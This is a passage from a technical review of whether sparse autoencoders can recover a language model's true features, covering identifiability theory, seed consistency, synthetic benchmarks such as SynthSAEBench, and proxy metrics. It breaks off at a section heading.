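If the latent variables are not Gaussian, a method can usually distinguish them from rotated versions. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be uniform between $-1$ and $1$, so that the points fill a square. The largest possible value of $u_1$ is $\sqrt{2}$, and it occurs only at the corner where both variables equal 1, which forces $u_2$ to be 0. The rotated variables are uncorrelated but no longer independent, so a method that looks for independent coordinates, such as independent component analysis (ICA), can reject them. ICA can recover independent variables from an invertible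 linear mixture if at most one of them is Gaussian, a classical result explained in the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024). It cannot determine their order, scale or shift, as *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes, because one can always relabel the variables or double one and halve its column of $A$. A fair score therefore has to ignore differences in order, scale and shift.

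Sparse variables are strongly non-Gaussian. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent and each is zero on 90% of inputs, exactly one is active (non-zero) on 18% of inputs, and those points lie on the two axes. The true coordinates have 0.2 non-zero values per input on average. Coordinates tilted by 45 degrees have 0.38, because both are non-zero on almost every input where $z_1$ or $z_2$ is active. An SAE's sparsity penalty relies on this difference.

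### Disentanglement and the impossibility theorem

All of this assumes that the data are a linear mixture, but images are not a linear mixture of an object's position and size. Research on disentanglement tries to learn a representation of such data in which each coordinate follows one factor of variation. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. For any two or more independent variables $z$ with a density, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, although every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every coordinate of $z$.

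The proof constructs $f$ from the Gaussian rotation. The function first replaces each variable by its percentile, which makes it uniform, and then replaces the percentile by the matching value of a standard normal variable. It rotates the resulting Gaussian vector with a matrix that has no zero entries, and then undoes the first two conversions. For example, suppose position and size are uniform between 0 and 1. The point (0.84, 0.5) has normal values 1 and 0. The $u$ formulas above turn these into 0.71 and 0.71, which convert back to (0.76, 0.76). The point (0.5, 0.5) stays where it is. If an object's position changes from 0.5 to 0.84 while its size stays at 0.5, both new coordinates therefore change.

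If one function generates images from $z$, a second function can generate the same images from $f(z)$ by first inverting $f$. Uniform variables are identifiable in the linear case because a linear map cannot bend the square in this way, but an unrestricted map can. Theorists have restored identifiability by restricting the map. For instance, *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) assumes that the latent variables influence the observed ones in a sparse pattern.

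Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility that disentanglement can work in practice, but only if a method's built-in assumptions happen to fit the data, so they argue that researchers should state those assumptions. To see how well existing assumptions worked, they trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images with known factors. They compared six variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few noisy numbers (ten here) and reconstructs the image from them. Each variant used a different penalty to encourage disentanglement, and they trained it at six penalty strengths with 50 random seeds for each. They scored the models using six measures of disentanglement.

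On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the other 41%. A researcher who ran each method once could easily have ranked two methods by luck. Scores that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, had no consistent relation to disentanglement, so she couldn't have used them to pick out the good runs. Settings that had done well elsewhere helped little, since on a different data set and a different measure they matched or beat a randomly chosen model in only 54.9% of trials.

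These results fit the theorem but do not follow from it, since training runs can also settle on different solutions when only one is correct. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024), which was modeled on this experiment, found that the features SAEs extract are also sensitive to built-in assumptions.

### When sparsity determines the dictionary

An SAE assumes a linear mixture, so the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But it learns more directions than the activations have dimensions, so many dictionaries can reproduce the same activations. Sparsity is the only criterion for choosing between them.

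If only one feature is active at a time, every activation lies on a line through the origin in that feature's direction. If two are active at a time, the activations lie on planes. The plane of features 1 and 2 meets the plane of features 1 and 3 in a line, which is the direction of feature 1. Recovering the directions therefore requires data with enough different combinations of features, and directions that don't overlap in a way that makes two combinations look alike.

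The usual condition for the second requirement uses the spark of a dictionary, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states that if the spark is greater than $2k$, no activation has two different codes with at most $k$ active features each. If one did, subtracting one code from the other would give a linear dependence among at most $2k$ directions. Among random directions in $n$ dimensions, any $n$ are almost surely independent, so the spark is $n+1$ and codes with up to $n/2$ active features are unique. The standard setting of SynthSAEBench has 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active features, far below the limit of 384, so its difficulty must come from something else, such as correlated features or the search for the dictionary. When activations are noisy, a large spark is not enough for uniqueness.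 *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists stronger conditions, such as a low cosine between every pair of directions, and notes that researchers know little about whether the dictionaries SAEs learn satisfy them.

These conditions make the code unique once the dictionary is known. It is harder to establish whether the data also determine the dictionary. One theorem guarantees that some set of $k\binom{K}{k}^2$ $k$-sparse codes is enough to determine a dictionary of $K$ directions, up to order and scale. For 16 features with three active at a time, that is 940,800 codes, and the number grows very fast with $K$.

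*Dictionary Identification* (Gribonval and Schnass, 2009) found that far fewer samples are needed when the data is random. It considers all exact factorisations of the data into a dictionary and coefficients, and minimises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, as an SAE's sparsity penalty does approximately. Each coefficient is zero with some probability and Gaussian otherwise. The zeros make its overall distribution non-Gaussian, so the rotation argument fails. If the dictionary has as many directions as dimensions and they overlap little enough, the true dictionary is a local minimum with high probability, given about $CK\log K$ samples for some constant $C$. *On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011) extended the result to dictionaries with more directions than dimensions.

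The theorem guarantees only local recovery. A search that starts close enough to the true dictionary will settle on it, but the theorem doesn't rule out other minima, and an SAE starts from random weights. A later theorem in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) is closer to the SAE setting. It covers an unknown number of features, including more features than dimensions, and identifies the smallest set that accounts for the data, but it still limits how many features can be active on one input.

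Dependence between features can prevent an SAE from recovering them even without noise. Suppose "dog" and "golden retriever" have perpendicular directions $d$ and $r$, both have strength 1 when active, and "golden retriever" is active only when "dog" is. The true code for a retriever has two active units and a total activity of 2. Another dictionary replaces $r$ with the unit-length direction $(d+r)/\sqrt{2}$ and represents a retriever with one active unit, whose activity is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. This dictionary reconstructs the data just as well and its code is sparser, so it has a lower SAE loss than the true one. The recovery theorems exclude this case by assuming that features occur independently or that the data contain a wide enough range of feature combinations.

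### The limit of a one-step encoder

Even with the right dictionary, an SAE may not find the right code. Classical sparse coding searches for the best code for each activation separately. An SAE's encoder computes the code in one step, which takes far less computation. Researchers call this amortised inference because training the encoder once replaces a separate search for each input. The amortisation gap is how much worse the resulting code is than the best sparse code.

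O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that the amortisation gap cannot be zero when there are more features than dimensions and at least two can be active together. Three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, illustrate why. If strengths cannot be negative, every point in the plane has exactly one code with at most two active features. Suppose each unit's encoder weights equal its feature's direction. When only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the inputs to ReLU are 1, $-0.5$ and $-0.5$, and ReLU turns these into the correct code. When features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, their units output only 0.5 each. If feature 1 has strength 0.2 and feature 2 has strength 1, unit 1's input to ReLU is $0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$, so ReLU sets it to zero and the SAE misses the feature.

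No other choice of weights solves the problem. Unit 1 must give the same reading for feature 1 whether or not feature 2 or feature 3 is present, so its weights must be perpendicular to both. In a plane, only the zero vector meets this condition, and a unit with zero weights cannot respond to feature 1. The general proof derives a contradiction from rank, since perfect encoding of $N$ features needs a matrix of rank $N$, but activations with $M$ dimensions allow a rank of at most $M$.

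The theorem requires exact strengths for every possible sparse code. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it is compatible with earlier proofs that a one-step encoder recovers most randomly drawn codes when training starts near the true dictionary. How far one-step encoders fall short in practice has to be measured. In their main synthetic test, with 16 features in eight dimensions and three active at a time, they first trained encoders directly on the true codes. An encoder with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher in MCC than the one-step encoder. When the methods had to learn both codes and dictionary, sparse coding recovered the codes more than 10% better than the SAE did. These tests used independent features and an older SAE design.

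A stronger encoder can improve an SAE's reconstruction without helping it learn the planted directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found this with SAEs that choose their units one at a time, subtracting each unit's contribution before choosing the next. These SAEs reconstructed activations better by fitting the interference between features. On GPT-2, however, O'Neill and colleagues found that units from an encoder with a hidden layer were easier to describe than ordinary SAE units. Descriptions predicted their activity with a median F1 of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary units. Because GPT-2 has no ground truth, this doesn't show that the units were closer to the model's own features.

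### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Researchers can't check a dictionary against the true latent variables of a real model, but they can compare two dictionaries with each other. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a unit as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner in the other SAE with a cosine of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 30% of their units on the language model Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 units per SAE, and 42% on the much smaller Pythia-160M, with about 33,000. Unrelated dictionaries of this size would share almost nothing at that threshold, so the SAEs find some common structure, but most of each dictionary depends on the starting weights.

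Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched units only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the units in one SAE still had no partner in any of the other eight. Some of these units looked meaningful. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but its alignment with its assigned partner in the other SAE was 0.10. The overlap between SAEs increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries.

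Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, but that one shouldn't treat its units as a complete list of the features the model uses. The low overlap doesn't prove that the features are unidentifiable. Paulo and Belrose attribute it to the loss having many local minima. Another possible explanation is that the model has more features than the SAE has units, so two SAEs could each find a different subset of them.

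Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that inconsistency is a fault that researchers can measure and reduce. They compute MCC between two learned dictionaries rather than a learned and a true one. To test whether this pairwise score can substitute for measuring recovery, they planted 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest activations (TopK SAEs), with $k$ set to the true value, reached an MCC of 0.97 with the planted dictionary, while standard SAEs reached 0.63. The pairwise scores converged to values similar to these.

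The comparison has no random baseline. It needs one because, in eight dimensions, the best of 16 random directions typically has an absolute cosine of 0.68 with a given feature. One-to-one matching lowers the average to roughly 0.6. By this estimate, the standard SAEs did little better than random directions, while the TopK SAEs did far better.

Song and colleagues explain the TopK result with the uniqueness theorem for sparse dictionaries. If two SAEs perfectly reconstruct a rich enough data set, with $k$ active units per input and dictionaries that satisfy the spark condition, their dictionaries must be the same up to order and scale. They argue that training encourages the spark condition because it pushes the encoder to recover the exact code that produced each activation. But no such encoder can exist when there are more units than dimensions, by the argument of O'Neill and colleagues.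 Keeping only the $k$ largest values doesn't help, since each one is still computed linearly from the activation. A TopK SAE can therefore only approach the ideal that the theorem describes. The experiment also used only 50,000 samples, while the theorem requires 940,800, so the theorem's conditions are evidently stricter than necessary.

On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 units reached a pairwise score of about 0.80. This isn't directly comparable with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose reported, because 0.80 is an average cosine and 42% is the share of units that pass a threshold. The SAEs were also half the size, and Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest consistency. Agreement was strongest for common features, with matched units averaging a cosine of 0.96 in the most active group and 0.51 in the least active. Rare features, which may be the ones safety researchers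 care about, are therefore the least likely to reappear in a second run.

The number of units matters too. With 160 units for 80 planted features, the learned dictionaries had an MCC of 0.95 with the planted features but 0.77 with each other, since different runs used their spare units differently. With 80 units for 800 features, the scores were 0.75 and 0.60. In these experiments, agreement between runs underestimated recovery.

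Pairwise consistency can overstate how well a method recovers the true variables, because a method can give the same wrong answer every time. For two equally strong, correlated variables in a plane, PCA returns the same two diagonals on every run, so its pairwise score is 1 although neither diagonal is a true direction. Two SAEs may also both learn the merged "dog and golden retriever" direction because it lowers the loss. Low consistency is a good reason to distrust individual units, but high consistency is weaker evidence that they are correct. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds and presenting SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

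### Failed methods and unsolvable tasks

Theory helps to tell whether a low benchmark score reflects a failure of the method or a task it could not have solved. If an experimenter plants independent Gaussian variables of equal variance and mixes them linearly, a low score does not count against a method that uses no labels. The same task can serve as a negative control. A method that reliably recovers those variables better than random directions do must be using some other source of information, perhaps because the experimenter aligned the planted directions with individual neurons.

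A method's size may also limit what it can recover. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), the SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench have far fewer units than there are planted features. The paper treats the 4,096 most frequent features, one per unit, as the ones such an SAE could learn, and uses questions about the rest as negative controls. It also includes an oracle SAE with exactly those 4,096 directions and the correct activities, so its MCC and F1 are 1 by construction. The split between learnable and unlearnable features is an assumption, since an SAE may use its units differently, but it gives a clear idea of the best possible result at that size.

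When a method scores poorly on an identifiable task, the experimenter can look for the cause by giving the method part of the answer. O'Neill and colleagues fixed the true dictionary and trained only the encoder, so any remaining error came from the encoding step. The experimenter can also start training at the true dictionary. If the dictionary stays there, the loss has a minimum at or near the truth, and training from random starting weights failed to find it, which more seeds or better training might fix. If the dictionary drifts away and the loss falls, as it would for the dog and the retriever, a different dictionary has a lower loss than the true one, and training for longer will not help.

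## Sparse autoencoders on generated activations with planted features

Experimenters can generate activations directly, without a network, so that the results don't depend on whether a network learned the planted features. They choose the feature directions, decide which features are active for each input and how strongly, and add the scaled directions to get an activation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard such data as a minimum standard, because an SAE design that fails when its main assumption holds exactly is unlikely to work on a language model.

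The approach dates to small experiments in 2022, when Elhage and colleagues planted features in the inputs of tiny networks to study superposition, and Sharkey, Braun and Millidge used SAEs to recover planted features. According to Korznikov and colleagues, synthetic tests since then have typically had about two features per dimension. SAEs on language models often have 32 to 256 units per dimension, so these tests may have made the problem look easier than it is.

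### Equal frequencies and long tails

Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features in only 100 dimensions, each with a random direction. In the simpler setting, every feature was active on 0.625% of inputs, independently of the others, so about 20 were active at a time. In the more realistic setting, the frequencies ranged from about 6% down to three in a million, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and about 20 features were again active on average. The SAEs had 3,200 units and a target L0 of 20, matching the number of planted features and the average number active.

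The experiment compared four SAE designs, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active units. TopK keeps the 20 largest values on each input. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch of inputs, so the average is 20 active units per input, but individual inputs can have more or fewer. JumpReLU gives each unit a learned threshold and sets any value below it to zero. A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs each activation several times, first with a small group of units and then with larger groups that include the smaller ones. This pushes common, general features into the smallest group.

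When the planted features were equally frequent, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any direction that BatchTopK learned, whereas TopK recovered 99.9% of them. When the frequencies were long-tailed, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%.

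TopK's near-perfect score helps interpret the failures because it shows that the data determine the directions and that training can find them. The reason for TopK's success is less clear. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its rigid limit leaves training less room to settle on a different solution. That limit is often wrong, since the number of active features varies between inputs with a standard deviation of about 4.5. BatchTopK, unlike TopK, can adapt to this variation, yet it did far worse.

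A theorem in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation. It extends the result of O'Neill and colleagues on one-step encoders. If a feature's direction partly overlaps with another's, a unit that fires based on a single weighted sum of the activation cannot compute the exact probability that its feature is active. The theorem covers JumpReLU, as well as BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs once they use a fixed threshold. It doesn't cover TopK, which keeps only the 20 most active units, so whether one unit fires depends on all the others. Nor does it show that TopK gets the probabilities right. The theorem is about detecting features, not learning their directions.

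In the long-tailed setting, the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features. Matryoshka SAEs found slightly more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones. Counting every feature equally makes the result look worse than weighting features by frequency would. If the recovered 8% were the most common features, they would account for about 55% of all feature activity, and TopK's 43% would account for almost 99%. Explained variance depends on activity, so a good part of the 71% may come from features that the SAEs recovered. That isn't possible in the equal-frequency setting, where the 3 recovered features out of 3,200 contribute almost nothing.

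Korznikov and colleagues attribute the bias towards frequent features to the reconstruction objective, but slow learning could produce the same pattern. Vafaii and colleagues show that, if the SAE's codes are held fixed, plain gradient descent corrects a feature's direction at a rate proportional to the feature's frequency. Here the most common feature is 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. More training might therefore recover some of the missing features, although finding a rare but important feature would still require that extra training.

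### How random directions explain most of the variance

An SAE with 3,200 directions doesn't need the right ones to reconstruct well, because it can choose the 20 that happen to suit each input. A rough calculation shows how far this can go. Take any activation in 100 dimensions and a dictionary of 3,200 random directions. As with a single feature, the best match has a cosine of about 0.35, so subtracting the component along it removes about 12% of the squared length. The best match for the remainder then removes about 12% of what is left, and so on. After 20 picks, the remaining share is about

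$$(1 - 0.12)^{20} \approx 0.08.$$

Twenty greedy picks from a dictionary that contains no planted feature therefore remove roughly 90% of the squared length. This is a slight overestimate, because the calculation treats each remainder as unrelated to the dictionary. A cruder formula, from the appendix of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, estimates the best cosine among $N$ random directions in $D$ dimensions as about $\sqrt{\ln N / D}$. That gives 0.28 here, so each pick would remove about 8% of the remaining squared length, and 20 picks would still remove about 80% of the total.

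Principal component analysis would be a misleading baseline for these data. When the planted features occur equally often, the activations spread almost evenly over all 100 dimensions, so the first 20 components would explain only about a quarter of the variance. An SAE that explains 67% would beat that baseline despite doing worse than greedy selection from random directions.

The trained SAEs fall short of the greedy figure partly because their encoders compute all the units' values in one step. Suppose each unit's encoder weights equal its feature's direction. In the equal-frequency data, a unit's input is about 1 when its feature is active. When its feature is inactive, the 20 or so active features still typically shift that input up or down by nearly 0.5. About 3,180 features are inactive at any time, so by chance around 50 of their units will have a larger input than a typical active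 unit. Even with the true dictionary, this encoder would therefore activate many of the wrong units.

This fits a result from the theory of superposition that Shi and colleagues report. To recover every combination of active features, a single linear map needs a number of dimensions that grows almost quadratically with the number of active features, while sparse optimisation can do so with a number that grows almost linearly. Ignoring constants, a linear map would need roughly 400 dimensions for 20 active features, and these data have 100. TopK nevertheless learned the right directions, presumably because errors on individual inputs average out over training. Korznikov and colleagues scored only directions in this experiment, so we can't tell from it how often TopK's units fired at the right times.

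### SynthSAEBench

The features in that experiment are independent, but features in language models are unlikely to be. SynthSAEBench includes dependence between features and is larger, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the planted directions overlap about as much as a billion features would in Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google.

To correlate the features, the generator draws 25 random numbers for each input, which all the features share. Each feature has its own fixed weights on these numbers. The generator adds the weighted numbers to some noise drawn separately for each feature, and the feature becomes active if the total passes its threshold. Features with similar weights are therefore active together more often than chance, and features with opposite weights less often. This method also avoids storing a correlation for each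 of the 134 million pairs of features. At the standard setting, the totals for two features typically have a correlation of about 0.05 in either direction, so this source of dependence is weak.

The hierarchy is much stronger, with 128 trees that each have a root feature, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. The trees contain 10,880 features, and the other 5,504 are outside them. A child can be active only when its parent is, and its strength rises and falls with the parent's. Siblings exclude each other, as "dog" and "bird" would for a single animal. If several siblings pass their thresholds together, the generator keeps one at random and switches off the rest.

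These rules would make the lower features far too rare, so the generator raises their activation probabilities beforehand. Suppose a root feature is active on 10% of inputs and each of its four children should be active on 2%. Each child then has to be active on 20% of the parent's inputs. On average, 0.6 of its three siblings are also active, so the generator multiplies the 20% by 1.6, and the child passes its threshold 32% of the time. After the parent rule and the random choice between siblings, each child is active on 1.97% of inputs, close to the target. The correction is only approximate, and correlations between siblings can make it less accurate.

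Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs with 4,096 units each on 200 million samples, at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs scored highest on both MCC and F1 but reconstructed poorly. JumpReLU and BatchTopK had similar, middling scores. A standard SAE with the original sparsity penalty did poorly on most metrics. Matching Pursuit reconstructed best but recovered the planted features poorly. Raising L0 increased recall and reduced precision, as expected when more units fire.

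The best MCC was 0.78. The paper doesn't include random directions as a baseline, but the best match for a random direction has an estimated cosine of only about 0.15, so 0.78 is far above chance. An SAE on this benchmark clearly learns something about the planted features, whereas three of the four designs in the smaller experiment with equal frequencies learned almost nothing.

The best SAE F1 was about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for logistic regression probes. The probes were trained with labels, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tuned each probe's decision threshold, trying 499 values and keeping the one with the best F1 on separate validation data. But they counted an SAE unit as firing whenever its activity was above zero. Some of the gap may therefore come from weak, spurious activity that a tuned threshold would remove.

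### Better reconstruction with worse features

Matching Pursuit SAEs have no separate encoder. They select one unit at a time and subtract its contribution before selecting the next. This is the greedy procedure from the calculation above, except that training can adjust the dictionary.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features by reducing the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, with an L0 of 25. As the overlap grew, Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance, but its MCC and F1 fell. All the other designs explained less of the variance.

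The random-dictionary calculation suggests why. In 1,536 dimensions, the best of 4,096 random directions removes less than 1% of an activation's squared length. Twenty-five greedy picks remove about 20%, compared with about 35% in 768 dimensions and about 70% in 256. With fewer dimensions, a design that can repeatedly pick and subtract directions can explain more variance without the true features. The same explained variance is therefore weaker evidence of recovery in the 100-dimensional experiment than in the 768-dimensional one.

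### Absorption and hedging

Researchers distinguish two ways in which dependence between features leads an SAE to a wrong dictionary, and both have a simple geometric explanation.

Feature absorption happens with hierarchical features. In the earlier example of the dog and the golden retriever, the retriever unit absorbs the dog direction, and the dog unit doesn't fire on retrievers. If one dog in five is a retriever, the dog unit misses a fifth of all dogs, which gives it a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89, even though its direction is exactly right. The retriever unit fires at the right times, but its cosine with the true retriever direction is only 0.71. A researcher who used the dog unit as a dog detector would be misled, because it would work on every breed except retrievers.

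Feature hedging happens when an SAE has too few units for correlated features. Suppose that features A and B have perpendicular directions, that B is active on half of A's inputs and never without A, and that both have strength 1 when active. The SAE has one unit left for the pair. If that unit points along A, it can't reconstruct B, and the average squared error on A's inputs is 0.5. Tilting the unit about 32 degrees towards B lowers the error to 0.19, so training will tilt it, and its cosine with A will drop to 0.85. The unit can still fire on exactly the inputs where A is active, so its F1 as a detector of A can be 1.

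These examples may explain why Matryoshka SAEs do well on SynthSAEBench. Their smallest group of units has to reconstruct every activation on its own. If that group contains a dog unit but no retriever unit, the dog unit has to fire on retrievers too, which works against absorption. Independent features form no hierarchy for the nested groups to use, and in the experiment with 3,200 of them, the Matryoshka design had no clear advantage over BatchTopK.

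### Two rankings on one benchmark

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka SAEs came last instead of first. TopK came first, as in their own experiment. The two groups used different settings and metrics.

| | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | Standard, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka, Matching Pursuit | TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka |
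| Units | 4,096 | Not stated for this benchmark; 3,200 in their own experiment |
| Target L0 (true value 34) | 15 to 45 | 20 and 100 |
| Training | 200 million samples, with settings adjusted to the benchmark | Settings carried over from their own experiment |
| Score for directions | One-to-one matching (MCC) | Average best cosine, without one-to-one matching |
| Highest score | Matryoshka, 0.78 | TopK, 0.64 at L0 20 and 0.83 at L0 100 |
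| Matryoshka's score | 0.78 | 0.31 at L0 20 and 0.38 at L0 100 |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, so their results don't contradict its first place in the other paper. The two papers do conflict on Matryoshka SAEs, which beat BatchTopK and JumpReLU in one and lose to both in the other.

The scores also differ, but this alone can't explain the conflict. Korznikov and colleagues describe theirs as the mean maximum cosine between true and learned features, which could be an average over the planted features or over the SAE units. If it is an average over features, the SAEs must have had many more than 3,200 units. With only 3,200, each unit would have to represent about five features. Its best direction would be midway between them, with a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ to each, or slightly more where they overlap, which is well below TopK's 0.64 and 0.83.

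If it is instead an average over units, TopK's scores are possible, but Matryoshka's 0.31 is hard to reconcile with 0.78, because a score that lets several units match the same feature should normally be at least as high as MCC for the same SAE. On either reading, the two groups must have trained rather different SAEs.

Training is a likely cause of that difference. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs did much worse at low L0 because many of their units almost never fired. They wrote an extra loss term for this design that trains such units separately within each nested group, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Neither an L0 of 20 nor an L0 of 100 is close to the true value of 34. At 20, a Matryoshka SAE trained without the extra term could lose much of its dictionary, and at 100 it would have about three times as many active units as there are active features.

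Too little training can also produce an effect that looks like a property of the design. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes an example from a replication of the 2022 toy models. A network with 20 features and 20 dimensions has enough dimensions to give each feature its own. But when each feature was absent 99% of the time, 82% of the features appeared to be in superposition because the network had not been trained enough.

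To settle the ranking, someone could train TopK and Matryoshka SAEs of equal width under both sets of settings and report both scores. Until then, neither ranking is a good reason to choose a design. On language models, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues) found that Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse on the usual proxy scores but separated features much better, which is closer to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's ranking.

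Korznikov and colleagues call TopK's success an artefact of their simplified data, because TopK SAEs with partly random weights scored about as well as fully trained ones on a language model. This argument is weak, since the paper's main claim is that such scores cannot show whether an SAE has found the right features. TopK also leads on SynthSAEBench, where features do depend on each other, which is evidence against the artefact explanation.

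### SAEs with too few units

One could object that SynthSAEBench guarantees failure because it tests SAEs with 4,096 units on data with 16,384 features. The hedging example shows that features without their own unit can distort what the existing units learn, so a low score might result from the chosen width and be weak evidence about the SAE's design.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SAEs on language models are always in this position, and they consider hedging the problem that better designs should solve. That goal is reasonable, but their reply doesn't show that it is achievable. Without knowing the highest score a narrow SAE can reach, we can't judge how bad a score of 0.78 is.

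Chanin's follow-up, *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, puts that ceiling at an MCC of about 0.87. He trained a dictionary of 4,096 units using the true feature activity, so that no encoding errors could interfere. He also let Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, search for improvements in a loop, with occasional suggestions from him. Claude raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and the best MCC from 0.78 to 0.84 with the same number of units.

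The objection therefore applies to the directions an SAE learns, but not to when its units fire. With 4,096 units and the usual reconstruction loss, even perfect codes leave the directions noticeably tilted. But a narrow SAE can detect its features almost as well as the labeled probes can. This surprised Chanin, who had expected hedging to impair detection too. In the small hedging example, the unit also fired at exactly the right times although its direction was wrong. Most of the original gap in F1 thus came from the SAEs' designs or their training.

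One of the improvements was an encoder that revises its first code over a few steps. With more than about three steps, explained variance rose but the units matched the planted features less well, much as with Matching Pursuit. Bussmann, who helped to design BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, reports a better result, an F1 of 0.989, from a correction applied after training. The procedure checks each active unit and switches it off if removing it wouldn't hurt the reconstruction. Its score is higher than that of the labeled probes, so the probes don't set an upper limit. Each linear probe detects a single feature, whereas this procedure takes into account what the other active units already explain.

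These gains come from repeated attempts to raise the score on one synthetic model. Chanin suspects that some of them are specific to that model and plans to test them on variants with other properties. He had not been able to confirm the gains on language models, where one of the changes seemed to make the SAE fail.

Another way to test the objection is to give the SAE one unit for each planted feature. Vafaii and colleagues did this on SynthSAEBench, training SAEs with 16,384 units. Their own method, BeFOND, scored higher than BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on MCC, F1, and F1 for the rarest quarter of the features. The established designs therefore left some features unrecovered even when they had enough units for all of them.

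BeFOND has no encoder. It starts with a guess about which features are active and revises it repeatedly, letting units with overlapping directions suppress each other. The paper compares this to finding a wet lawn, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less so, even without new evidence about the sprinkler itself. Without this competition between units, recovery fell as the overlap between features grew. BeFOND also adjusts its learning rule so that it doesn't learn features more slowly just because they are rare.

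Matching Pursuit also works in several steps, but it recovered less as overlap grew, while BeFOND's MCC declined only modestly. One difference is that Matching Pursuit never removes a unit after selecting it, whereas BeFOND can lower its belief in a feature when another explains the activation better. Repeated inference seems to help only if it can correct earlier mistakes.

The benchmark may favour BeFOND, whose units are either on or off, because the planted strengths vary little. Their averages are between 4 and 5, with a typical standard deviation of about 0.5, though scaling by the parent's strength adds some variation. In a separate test of their five designs, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised that standard deviation as high as 10. F1 fell for all five because weak activity became hard to distinguish from interference. MCC rose, and the standard SAE had the highest MCC. Running BeFOND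 through the same test would show how much of its lead depends on features having nearly constant strength.

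## Whether the scores used on real models can tell a good method from a random one

Researchers don't have a list of the true features in a real language model, so they judge SAEs by proxy scores, most often those in SAEBench, the suite by Karvonen and colleagues. A proxy score is useful only if good SAEs do better on it than bad ones. Researchers have checked this by randomising parts of the SAE, by randomising the language model, and by computing the scores on synthetic activations, where they know how well each SAE recovered the planted features.

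### What the scores measure

Automated interpretation (AutoInterp) tests whether a short description predicts when an SAE unit fires. One language model reads texts that strongly activate the unit and writes a description. A second model uses the description to guess whether each new text activates the unit. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the score as the share of correct guesses. If half the texts activate the unit, random guessing scores 0.5.

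Sparse probing tests whether a few units capture a concept. The researcher picks the $k$ units that best indicate some property of a text, such as being in French, and trains a linear classifier on those units alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy. A newer version, sae-probes, uses 113 data sets instead of five and tunes the classifier more carefully.

RAVEL tests whether a researcher can edit one fact through the SAE without changing others. In an example from Korznikov and colleagues, the researcher encodes the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo" and trains a mask that selects which units' values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages how well the edit changes the target fact and how well it preserves the others.

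In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), the researcher trains one probe for each of several related classes, such as four professions, then removes the $N$ units that the probe for one profession depends on most. The score is the drop in that probe's accuracy minus the average drop for the other three probes.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether removing selected units can correct a deliberately biased probe. For example, the evaluator trains a probe to recognise doctors on biographies in which all the doctors are men and everyone else is a woman, so the probe can rely on gender. The evaluator then removes the $N$ units most associated with gender. The score is the fraction of the accuracy lost to the bias that this removal recovers, measured on balanced data. The standard $N$ for both SCR and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) is 10, but SAEBench reports scores for $N$ up to 500.

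### SAEs with random parts

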